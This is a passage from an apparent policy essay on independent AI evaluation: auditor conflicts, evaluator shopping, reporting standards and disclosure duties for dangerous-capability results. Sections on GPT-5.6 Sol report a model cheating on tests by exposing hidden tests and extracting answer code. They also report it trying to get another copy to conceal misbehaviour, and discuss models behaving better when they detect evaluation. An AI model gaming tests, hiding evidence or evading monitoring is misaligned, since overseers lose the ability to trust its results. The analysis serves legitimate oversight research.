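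A hospital reading that report would know less about the direction of the bias than the estimators did, since they knew that a conflicted adviser wanted a high guess. The organization that wrote the report needs access from developers but also has staff who fear AI catastrophe, so the hospital couldn't tell from the disclosure whether the true result was better or worse than the published one. It would still have to decide how far to discount the report. But a government agency with its own testers can use the same disclosure to decide which results to rerun first.

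The experiment is weak evidence against disclosure by established evaluators. The advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, while METR publishes under its own name and will want people to believe its next report. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein also found, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), that advisers who could turn down a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A consultancy might therefore give up a sales contract with a developer it evaluates if it had to disclose the contract, but a disclosure rule can do less about conflicts that come from a marriage or a past job.

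### The Gujarat audit trial

A field trial provides stronger evidence for changing who hires the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

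The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half stayed in the ordinary system. For the other half, the researchers made several changes at once:

- they assigned auditors to factories at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the factory
- independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

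Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys. Independent staff who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest people.

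The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for AI, because it suggests that companies do more about a problem when they expect the regulator to receive an honest account of it.

Because the trial made these changes together, it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeated measurements, or the central fee without random assignment. An AI law that copied only one of them might achieve much less. AI results are also harder to check. If a model's true rate of giving dangerous help were 12%, an honest rerun of 50 attempts would produce between 2 and 10 successes about 95% of the time. An official who got 3 successes could not, on that basis, accuse an evaluator who had reported 6 of inventing the result. To catch anything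 but gross dishonesty, re-checks would need several hundred attempts or access to the evaluator's transcripts.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Bond markets before 2008 show what can happen when companies choose among competing evaluators. Banks that packaged mortgages into bonds paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate how safe the bonds were. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the ones with the most favourable ratings. Investors saw only the ratings the bank had paid for. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

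Conflicts of interest weren't the only cause, because the agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, better isolates the effect of who pays. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. Between those dates, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. The gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too.

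Shopping for an auditor can mislead people even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a system has a serious flaw and three auditors each have an independent 30% chance of missing it. A developer that picks one without knowing its view has a 30% chance of a clean report. If the developer can hear all three preliminary views before signing a contract, the chance that at least one is clean rises to about 66%.

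The FRONTIER bill would stop a developer from hiding an IVO's report after hiring the IVO, but not from choosing the most lenient IVO at the start or changing IVOs later. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* treats this as a central flaw in IVO proposals, because developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. The more valuable the certificate, the more reason a developer has to choose a lenient IVO. Connecticut has created a pilot in which certification by an IVO would help a company defend itself in court, so a lenient IVO there could save its clients a lot of money.

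Disclosure helps more with shopping for a favorable auditor than with most conflicts. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must report when they change auditors and whether they disagreed with the old one. An AI law could similarly make developers tell the regulator which auditors they approached, which ones gave a preliminary view, and why they dropped any of them. The regulator could then question any auditor the developer had rejected.

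### Pooled funding, assignment and insurance

Koivula and Tlaie would have frontier companies pay into a common fund that selects and pays assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies in 2025. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set the criteria for assessors and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

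Five companies paying these amounts would raise $50 million to $250 million, enough for even the most demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. But a company unhappy with an assessor could stop contributing, unless the law made contributions compulsory. Developers would also still control access, which gives METR reason to stay on good terms with them even though it takes no fees. A fund would therefore need to come with a legal right of access like the one IVOs would have under the FRONTIER bill.

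A regulator could instead assign auditors directly and charge developers for the work. This would stop developers from shopping for auditors and come closer to the Gujarat trial. But a government that wanted to help its national AI companies could assign lenient auditors, and one that disliked a particular company could assign hostile ones. Random assignment from a list of licensed auditors limits this danger, although officials would still decide who gets a licence. Developers might also object to admitting an auditor who will inspect a rival's unreleased models next month. Confidentiality duties and a gap between assignments would reduce the risk of leaks.

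In 2010, the US Senate voted for a similar system in finance, in which a board would assign rating agencies to certain bonds. The final law told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the proposal first, and the commission published its study in 2012 without creating the board. Supporters of assigned AI auditors should expect the same kind of resistance.

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative. An insurer that has to pay for the harm a model causes would want an accurate assessment before setting the premium, because it would lose money if it underestimated the risk. The developer therefore couldn't get cheaper cover just by finding a flattering evaluator. IVOs under the FRONTIER bill would have much less at stake. They could lose their licences, but the bill would make them immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed.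 The only exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

Insurance fits ordinary losses better than catastrophes. If a policy paid out at most $1 billion and an accident caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer would bear 1% of the cost and might take too little care over the other 99%. It would also have few past catastrophes on which to base a premium. Koivula and Tlaie recognize that global, systemic AI risks are much harder to insure than car accidents, and also want stronger liability laws. An insurer also has no reason to publish what it finds. It might learn that a safeguard fails in 12 of 40 attempts, raise the premium and tell nobody else, so governments and deployers would still need a separate right to the result.

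All these schemes draw on the same small group of experts. An insurer, a fund or a regulator would each need people who can test whether a model helps with pathogens. Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. If only two IVOs had licences and one of them had a conflict, the regulator would have to assign the other.

The shortage makes it unwise to forbid every tie, but some can be removed with little harm. A law can ban payment that depends on an evaluation's results, make assessors sell their shares in any AI developer, and stop a firm from evaluating a company whose products it promotes. These rules leave assessors' expertise intact. The last rule might exclude a few large consultancies, which is a real drawback, but specialist organizations without such ties could do the testing while the consultancies reviewed other companies.

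Past jobs and friendships are harder to deal with, because they often come with the knowledge that makes someone a good evaluator. An evaluation organization can handle many of them through recusal, for example by assigning someone whose partner works at OpenAI to assess Google instead. A 12-month gap after leaving a developer seems reasonable for the lead assessor, while a recent employee could still explain to the team how the company's systems work. The organization should disclose any remaining ties in full to the regulator, and to deployers in enough detail to show who might gain from the result. An investigator with an old friend at the company is better than one who can't understand its logs, as long as someone without that tie rechecks a sample of the findings.

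## What a recipient needs in order to judge a result

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can send a government a number that nobody can interpret. In the pathogen case, "6 in 50" might describe the product customers use or a prototype the developer has already scrapped. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, treats an evaluation result as the performance of one specified system under one specified procedure. The system includes the model and the prompts, settings, tools and safeguards around it, while the procedure includes the tasks and the evaluator's access. Changing any of these can change the result.

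### Which version, and with which safeguards

SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026. All had the same underlying model but different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the separate filters for biological content rarely refused to help get DNA orders past safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with the public product's full safeguards always refused.

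"The model rarely refuses" and "the model always refuses" were therefore both true. A regulator that received only the first statement might try to delay the release over a weakness OpenAI had already fixed. If it received only the second, it wouldn't learn that an early version had depended on its filters. A laboratory with special permission to use the model without those filters would need to know which variant SecureBio had tested.

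Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refused harmful biology prompts less often than GPT-5.4 did. But the GPT-5.4 figure included refusals by its filters, while GPT-5.5's filters were off for the test, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave in public use. An official with only the two figures might think that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards. Conversely, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a developer can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only tests with the safeguards on. Those results don't show what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

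### Time, access and effort

SecureBio had four of the agreed five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, NPR reported, while the voluntary AEF-1 standard says 20 or more are often needed. Four days is enough to find some dangers, and the short time doesn't invalidate those findings. It matters more when testers find nothing, because they may have run out of time before reaching the right test. Recipients need to know that SecureBio cut its scope to fit the time, so that an official can ask what it left out and start there, and a deployer doesn't mistake an untested topic for a clean result.

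Extra time also lets evaluators test fixes. SecureBio gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and sent OpenAI its final report on 13 November. A four-day test might also have caught the weak refusals, but SecureBio would have had no time to test the updated versions.

The kind of access an evaluator had matters as well as its length. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, to measure what a model could do if someone defeated its safeguards. If an evaluator had only the public version, a low score might mean either that the model lacked a dangerous ability or that its safeguards blocked it.

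A low score can also mean that the testers didn't try very hard. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with GPT-5.5 and found its refusals relatively robust, though rewording a request sometimes weakened them. But SecureBio did not systematically test deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards and said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could succeed. A hospital that read only "relatively robust refusals" would not know about this important gap in the testing.

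### Scoring, repetition and missing tests

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions about pathogens and answers 8 of the other 10 correctly. It scores 8% if testers count refusals as wrong answers and 80% if they leave refusals out. The lower figure is closer to what an ordinary user would get. The higher one gives a rough idea of what someone might get after getting around the refusals, although the 10 questions the model answered may have been the easy ones. A regulator that compared one developer's 8% with another's 80%, without knowing how each counted refusals, could easily misjudge which model is more dangerous.

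Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 stated in every run that it would not help, but in many runs it then searched the web and proposed an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A reported refusal rate of 100% would be accurate but badly misleading.

The number of attempts determines how much of a result could be luck. If the 50 pathogen attempts were independent, 6 successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 24%. If the true rate were 12%, evaluators who stopped after 10 attempts would have had a 28% chance of seeing no successes. A deployer told that "testing found no harmful answers" could not tell whether that meant 10 clean attempts or 1,000. It takes about 300 clean attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

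Repeating a test many times doesn't make it relevant, however. SecureBio ran its 322-question virology test at least 10 times and gave GPT-5.5's score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. The model beat every human expert who had taken the test. The small margin suggests another run would give a similar score, but it doesn't show that the model's answers would help someone grow a virus in a laboratory.

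Leaving out unfavourable tests can make even a carefully measured result meaningless. Suppose a developer ran five sets of 10 attempts at a pathogen task, and the true success rate was 12% per attempt. There would be about an 80% chance that at least one set contained no successes. The developer could publish that set alone, with an accurate description of its method, and a regulator would have no reason to doubt it. The regulator needs to know how many sets the developer ran, even if it doesn't need all the transcripts.

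### Who could edit the report

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve METR's post. METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR put a similar notice on its earlier report about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

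A developer's power to remove findings from an evaluator's report mainly makes favorable findings less credible. The developer has little reason to remove praise, so criticism that survives its review is, if anything, more believable. A recipient that doesn't know about the review may take the absence of criticism as a sign that the evaluator found nothing wrong.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so they can identify confidential business information, but doesn't let them redact unfavourable findings. It also tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

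### Four ways to report the missing facts

Several groups have designed forms or databases to collect these facts. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general template, while the STREAM standard (McCaslin and colleagues) focuses on chemical and biological tests. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) extracts most of its information automatically from existing sources. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions and includes a checklist that evaluators complete for their own work.

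| Tool | What it asks for | What it covers | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | The auditors' identity, what they tested and how, their access and resources, how they were chosen and paid, and any independent review | AI audits and the evaluations behind them | A proposed template; its designers used it to score 20 existing reports |
| STREAM | Exact version, active safeguards, effort to draw out abilities, scoring, number of runs, and comparison with people | Chemical and biological benchmarks | A template and scoring guide, developed in consultation with 23 experts |
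| Evaluation Cards | Test settings, documentation, who reported the score, and whether scores are comparable | Public benchmark results | A live tool covering about 102,000 results for 5,816 models |
| AEF-1 | Access and time, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, methods, and redactions | Independent third-party evaluations | Several evaluators have adopted it, including SecureBio; METR has used its checklist |

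Reuel and colleagues say that most reporting formats remain proposals, partly because they require evaluators to fill in another form. Their tool doesn't require this, which is why its coverage is much wider. But it can't recover unpublished facts or reveal tests that a developer kept private.

Staufer and colleagues scored reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well at describing what the evaluators had tested (1.25), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and worst on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the work, so a report with no outside review could get full marks for that item if the omission was disclosed and explained. Reporting may have improved since early 2025.

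In Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they analysed lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These figures cover many kinds of benchmarks, including mathematics and coding, so they don't directly measure the quality of dangerous-capability reports. They do suggest that a regulator should be wary of a score reported by only one source.

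STREAM would be the most useful of the four for the technical side of the pathogen result. It calls for evaluators to report what score would indicate a dangerous ability or rule one out, and whether they registered in advance the conditions that would disprove their conclusions. A developer that had committed to treating any score above 5% as alarming could not easily decide afterwards that 12% was acceptable. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body, such as a government institute, which would add a statement to the public report. But a poor test can still satisfy a reporting standard, and STREAM's checklist doesn't cover who could edit the report.

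AEF-1 fills some of that gap, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its questions on conflicts are too narrow. For example, the questions cover whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. Evaluators can volunteer such facts, but a recipient shouldn't assume that a completed checklist includes them.

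A short notice could combine the best parts of STREAM and AEF-1. For the pathogen result, it might read: "We tested version 3 with production safeguards on. We made 50 attempts over four days and report all of them. Six produced detailed answers, which no virologist has checked. One evaluator owns shares in a rival of the developer. The developer could redact trade secrets but not change our conclusions." An official could use this to decide which parts to recheck.

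### An uncertain measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced useful information even though METR didn't trust its main estimate. The estimate was of the model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it used intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

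| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest was nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the cheating didn't resolve the uncertainty, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust.

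The finding that Sol cheated was clear, whichever estimate was right. A software firm that accepted any code that passed its automated tests would have good reason to keep those tests where Sol couldn't see or change them. It shouldn't expect exactly the same rate of cheating, since METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect it. A warning about cheating would probably be more useful to this firm than a precise time horizon.

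METR also concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An official could reasonably accept them for now, but should know that much of the evidence came from the company under evaluation. The next steps would be to get those scores and repeat the long tasks with the loopholes closed. An official who was given only the "11.3 hours" figure would not know that either step was needed.

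### When a model knows it is being tested

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

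A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A good result could then mean that the model is safe or that it detected the test. A bad result is harder to attribute to test detection, which would probably improve the model's behavior.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. Of these, 16 fail an ordinary safety test, but only 4 fail if the models can recognize the test. In both cases, the test also wrongly fails 4 of the 80 safe models.

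| | Models don't recognize the test | Models can recognize the test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Safe models that fail | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 5% | 17% |
| Chance that a model that fails is dangerous | 80% | 50% |

Before the test, each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If models can recognize the test, a pass lowers that chance only to 17%, so it provides almost no reassurance. A failure raises it to 50%. Because half of the failures are then false alarms, a failure is also weaker evidence than it would be if models could not recognize the test, but it still justifies an investigation.

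This conclusion depends on awareness making dangerous models behave better without making safe ones behave worse. A safe model might recognize an artificial scenario, treat it as a game, and break rules it would follow in real work. If 20 of the 80 safe models failed for this reason, a model that failed would have a 17% chance of being dangerous, slightly less than before the test. Evaluators should therefore say how realistic their scenario was and whether the model seemed to treat it as real.

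The claim is stronger for tests of ability, because noticing that it is taking a virology exam doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. The model can still deliberately do badly. Cheating can also inflate an alarming capability score, as Sol's estimate of more than 270 hours shows, so someone needs to check how the model got its answers.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is today. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for very long-term goals. Both could be right, because a model can behave differently under observation without having a long-term plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across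 settings and should be considered alongside the findings on awareness.

A recipient should ask how often the model mentioned being tested, whether the evaluators could read its reasoning, and whether it behaved differently when it seemed to suspect a test. A model might recognize a test without mentioning it, so a low count doesn't prove that it rarely did. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning but still said that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot show whether models are simply getting better at evading monitoring. It thinks evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out.

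## Whether the duty to disclose should be separate from a rule on reliability

In the pathogen case, a model gave detailed help in 6 of 50 attempts, and no virologist has checked the answers. Supporters of separating the duty to disclose from a rule on reliability would require the developer to report both facts and let the government decide how much weight to give the result.

Others would tie disclosure to reliability. One version would have developers report only validated results, so this developer would wait for a virologist to check its result before telling anyone. That would spare officials from investigating mistakes the developer could have found first. Another version would give legal weight to results that a certified auditor has approved. A court might presume that a developer with a certified model took reasonable care. This would help judges and juries, who can't easily assess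 a model themselves. It would also give developers a reason to accept a voluntary audit.

Both sides need some threshold for reporting, because developers run thousands of tests and a model answering a chemistry question should not by itself require a report. They disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a developer has to report it, and about whether the developer, which has the most to lose from a report, should decide if the evidence is strong enough.

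### What prosecutors must hand over

American criminal law treats disclosure and reliability as mostly separate. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors deny a defendant due process if they withhold favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. *Giglio v. United States* (1972) applied this rule to evidence that discredits a witness. The case against Giglio depended on a bank teller who had helped with the fraud, and a prosecutor had promised not to charge him if he testified. The jury never heard about the promise, so the Court ordered a new trial.

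An adverse result resembles *Brady* evidence because it weakens the case of the party that holds it. An evaluator's shares in a rival resemble the promise to the teller in *Giglio*. A law modelled on both decisions would make the developer disclose the 6 successes and the shares.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families wanted a jury to hear experts who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to admit scientific testimony only if it rests on reliable methods. Judges can consider a method's error rate and whether it has been tested, peer reviewed and accepted by scientists in the field. This test applies to evidence a party wants to use at trial. But under the federal rules for civil cases, a party can demand relevant documents from its opponent even if no judge would admit them.

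*Brady* has a serious weakness as a model for AI. In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), the Court defined evidence as material only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome. An appeal court can apply this test after seeing the whole trial, but a prosecutor has to apply it beforehand, without knowing what the defence will argue and usually while believing that the defendant is guilty. A developer that had to disclose only "material" results would similarly have to guess whether a result would change the government's mind about a model that the developer already thinks is safe.

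Criminal cases provide some evidence of what happens when the holder of information judges whether it is material. The National Registry of Exonerations reviewed 2,400 exonerations in 2020 and found that officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of them. These cases are not a random sample and include concealment by police, so the figure doesn't measure how often prosecutors misjudge materiality. But some states have concluded that the materiality test gives prosecutors too much discretion. Texas changed its law in 2013 after Michael Morton spent nearly 25 years in prison for a murder he didn't commit. Its prosecutors must now disclose information that tends to negate guilt, whether or not it would probably have changed the verdict.

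A rule on reliability can also narrow a duty to disclose. In *Wood v. Bartholomew* (1995), prosecutors had withheld polygraph results that cast doubt on a witness. The Supreme Court found no *Brady* violation, partly because the results were inadmissible and so could not have directly affected the trial. The defence might still have used them to decide what to investigate. An unvalidated AI result can likewise help an official decide which test to run next. A disclosure duty for AI should therefore expressly cover results too weak to use in court.

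The analogy to *Brady* supports treating disclosure and reliability as separate questions, but it does not support a constitutional duty to disclose. *Brady* protects someone whom the state is trying to punish, and a court can order a new trial if the prosecutor breaks the rule. No similar remedy exists once a model's weights are on thousands of computers, because the release cannot be redone.

### How chemical and device companies report risks

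Rules on dangerous products are a closer match. Under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk. In its guidance, the EPA tells companies not to wait for conclusive evidence and generally gives them 30 days to report. Under a similar rule, the developer in the pathogen case would probably have to report now and send the virologist's opinion later.

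The company still decides whether the information reasonably supports the conclusion, and companies have often read the rule narrowly. In 1991, the EPA offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their files for unreported risks, and companies sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports. Some of these probably didn't need reporting, since the offer gave companies a reason to report when in doubt. A clearer example is DuPont, which learned in 1981 that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The EPA learned of this two decades later from a source outside the company. DuPont paid a $10.25 million penalty in 2005 to settle this and other allegations, without admitting liability.

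The rule for pesticides leaves the company less discretion. Section 6(a)(2) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires a company with a registered pesticide to submit new factual information about the pesticide's unreasonable adverse effects. EPA regulations also require the company to submit certain expert opinions and to report stopping a relevant study early. The company can withhold information as clearly erroneous only if it finds a mistake in the data or calculations and the authors it can reach acknowledge the mistake in writing.

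That exception would work well for AI. Suppose 4 of the 6 successes were refusals that a scoring program had miscounted. The developer could correct the result with the evaluators' written agreement and report 2 successes. If the developer merely thought the test was unrealistic, it would have to report all 6 and could explain its objection in the same document.

The pesticide regulator already holds the studies that the company submitted to register the product, so it can compare a new finding with them. An American official who received the pathogen result would have no earlier studies to compare it with unless another law had required the developer to submit them.

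Medical-device rules address companies' fear that reporting a problem will be taken as an admission of fault. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report information that reasonably suggests a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Under 21 CFR 803.16, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the event, and the manufacturer can deny that it did. A claimant might still try to use the report to prove that the company knew about a problem. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers more protection by keeping the report itself out of evidence.

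### Why weak results should stay together

A result that proves little on its own can matter a great deal when combined with others. Suppose that one in ten models is dangerous, and that a test flags 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Suppose also that repeated tests are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely.

| Results for a model | Dangerous models with these results | Safe models with these results | Chance that the model is dangerous |
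|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| One flag | 600 | 1,800 | 25% |
| Two flags | 360 | 360 | 50% |
| Three flags | 216 | 72 | 75% |
| One pass | 400 | 7,200 | 5% |
| Two flags, then a pass | 144 | 288 | 33% |

The odds of danger start at 1:9. A flag is three times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones, so each flag triples the odds, to 3:9, then 9:9, then 27:9. A pass is half as common among dangerous models, so each pass halves the odds.

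Now suppose the law requires a report only when a result shows that the model is more likely dangerous than safe. The developer gets a flag, calculates a 25% chance of danger and doesn't report it. It judges two more flags separately, in the same way, and reports neither. The three flags together would put the chance of danger at 75%, but officials have received nothing and still think it is 10%.

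The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), when it told prosecutors to consider the effect of withheld evidence collectively, not item by item. A similar rule for developers would help if one company held all three flags, but not if the developer, a contractor and a university team each held one. None of them could consider the evidence together, so all three would need to report to the same office.

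Reliability rules can lead to the same mistake. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on exposure to industrial chemicals. The Supreme Court went one by one through the studies his experts relied on and upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude their opinions. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that scientists can reasonably reach a conclusion by weighing all the evidence together. An AI regulator that copied *Daubert* should apply it to the whole record. Otherwise, it might reject three flags one at a time even though together they justified action.

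Reporting only the good results causes a different error. If a model received two flags and a pass, the full record would give a 33% chance of danger. Someone who saw only the pass, and didn't know about the other tests, would calculate about 5%. Validation wouldn't prevent this, because the pass might be the best documented of the three results.

The result in this example depends heavily on the two tests being independent. Two evaluators might use the same questions or the same faulty grading program. If there were a 50% chance that the second test reproduced the first one's result, two flags would give about a 31% chance of danger instead of 50%. In the worst case, the second flag would add no information. Recipients therefore need to know what the tests have in common as well as how many flags there were.

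Nobody has reliable figures for how often real evaluations flag dangerous models and how often they flag safe ones, so an official can't apply this table directly to AI results. But if flags are more common among dangerous models and the tests are at least partly independent, discarding weak flags one by one loses information.

### False alarms and overloaded regulators

The same table supports the main objection to separation. Of the 2,400 models with one flag, 1,800 are safe, so a duty to report every flag would produce three false alarms for each dangerous model. A company could lose customers and investors over a result that a week of checking would have overturned.

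The harm from a false alarm depends on how the recipient responds. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $200 million of harm, and either of two precautions would prevent it. Switching off one feature costs $10 million and is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. Delaying the release costs $80 million and is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 40%. If one flag puts the chance between 5% and 40%, and a second raises it above 40%, then one flag justifies only switching off the feature, while two justify either precaution. A single standard of validation would therefore be too strict for switching off the feature or too lax for delaying the release.

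The best argument for separating the duty to disclose from a rule on reliability is probably that how reliable a result must be depends on its use, and the developer may not know what the government could do with it. An official might be able to repeat the test for a few thousand dollars, so a result that suggests even a 2% chance of danger could be worth having. If the developer withheld every result too weak to justify a fine, it would also withhold some that would justify a second test.

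Regulators could still receive more reports than they can read. If five developers each ran 2,000 automated tests a year, and every model were safe, a 20% false-alarm rate would produce 2,000 false alarms. If writing and following up a full report on each took 40 hours, the total would be 80,000 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 45 people. The 200 reports a year estimated earlier would be manageable, but that estimate depends on developers reporting only surprising or serious findings.

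In banking, too many reports can make the useful ones hard to find. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models a bank that faces fines for failing to report money laundering. If the fines are too high, the bank reports transactions that it doesn't really suspect. Investigators then can't tell from the reports which transactions the bank finds most suspicious.

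Takáts's argument is a problem for a simple duty to send everything. A developer's opinion of its results is useful even though it is biased, because its staff know the model and the test. But a law can require the developer to report that opinion without letting it withhold the results. The developer could list every flag in a line or two, mark the ones it considers serious, and write a full report only on those. Officials could read the serious ones first and check a random sample of the rest. If the sample contained serious weaknesses that the developer had not marked as serious, they would know to trust its labels less.

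### Deployers that overreact

A deployer usually can't repeat a test, so it has to decide what to do with a result it can't check. Canadian doctors faced a similar problem when manufacturers warned of possible faults in implanted heart defibrillators. They had to choose between leaving a device in place and operating to replace it. Paul Gould and Andrew Krahn studied these decisions in *Complications Associated With Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Replacement in Response to Device Advisories* (2006).

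Of 2,915 patients with an affected device, 533 had it replaced. Of those 533, 43 had complications, including 31 who needed another operation and two who died. Among all the patients, the researchers learned of only three malfunctions related to the warnings, and none harmed anyone. The study shows that a true warning about a rare fault can lead people to take a greater risk, although some replacements may have prevented a failure, so not every operation was necessarily a mistake.

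The hospital could make a similar mistake if it dropped its letter-drafting model over the pathogen result, which has no bearing on the letters. Staff might have to draft the letters themselves, and patients might wait longer for appointments.

This is a good reason to keep some raw results from deployers, but it doesn't justify waiting for validation in every case. Even if nobody had confirmed the payslip tool's failures, the bank could check incomes with employers for a few weeks. That would take only a little staff time if the alarm were false, and it could prevent many bad loans if the failures were real. For deployers, the better test is whether the flaw affects their use of the model and whether they can take an easy precaution. The notice should describe that precaution, because the defibrillator case suggests that a warning without one can make things worse.

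### A trigger for each level of urgency

Under tiered triggers, how quickly a developer reports and how much it writes would depend on the strength and urgency of the evidence. Arnold and Llerena suggest that loss of control or deception should be enough to require a report, but that a law shouldn't limit reporting to those cases. They would also let an agency adjust the list of reportable events, since some will become less important to report once people understand them well.

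The table gives one possible scheme. In every row, the developer would include the weaknesses and conflicts of interest it knows about.

| What the developer knows | What it tells the government | What it tells deployers |
|---|---|---|
| A routine test produced one unconfirmed flag | A line in a quarterly list of tests | Nothing, unless the flaw affects their use and they have a cheap precaution |
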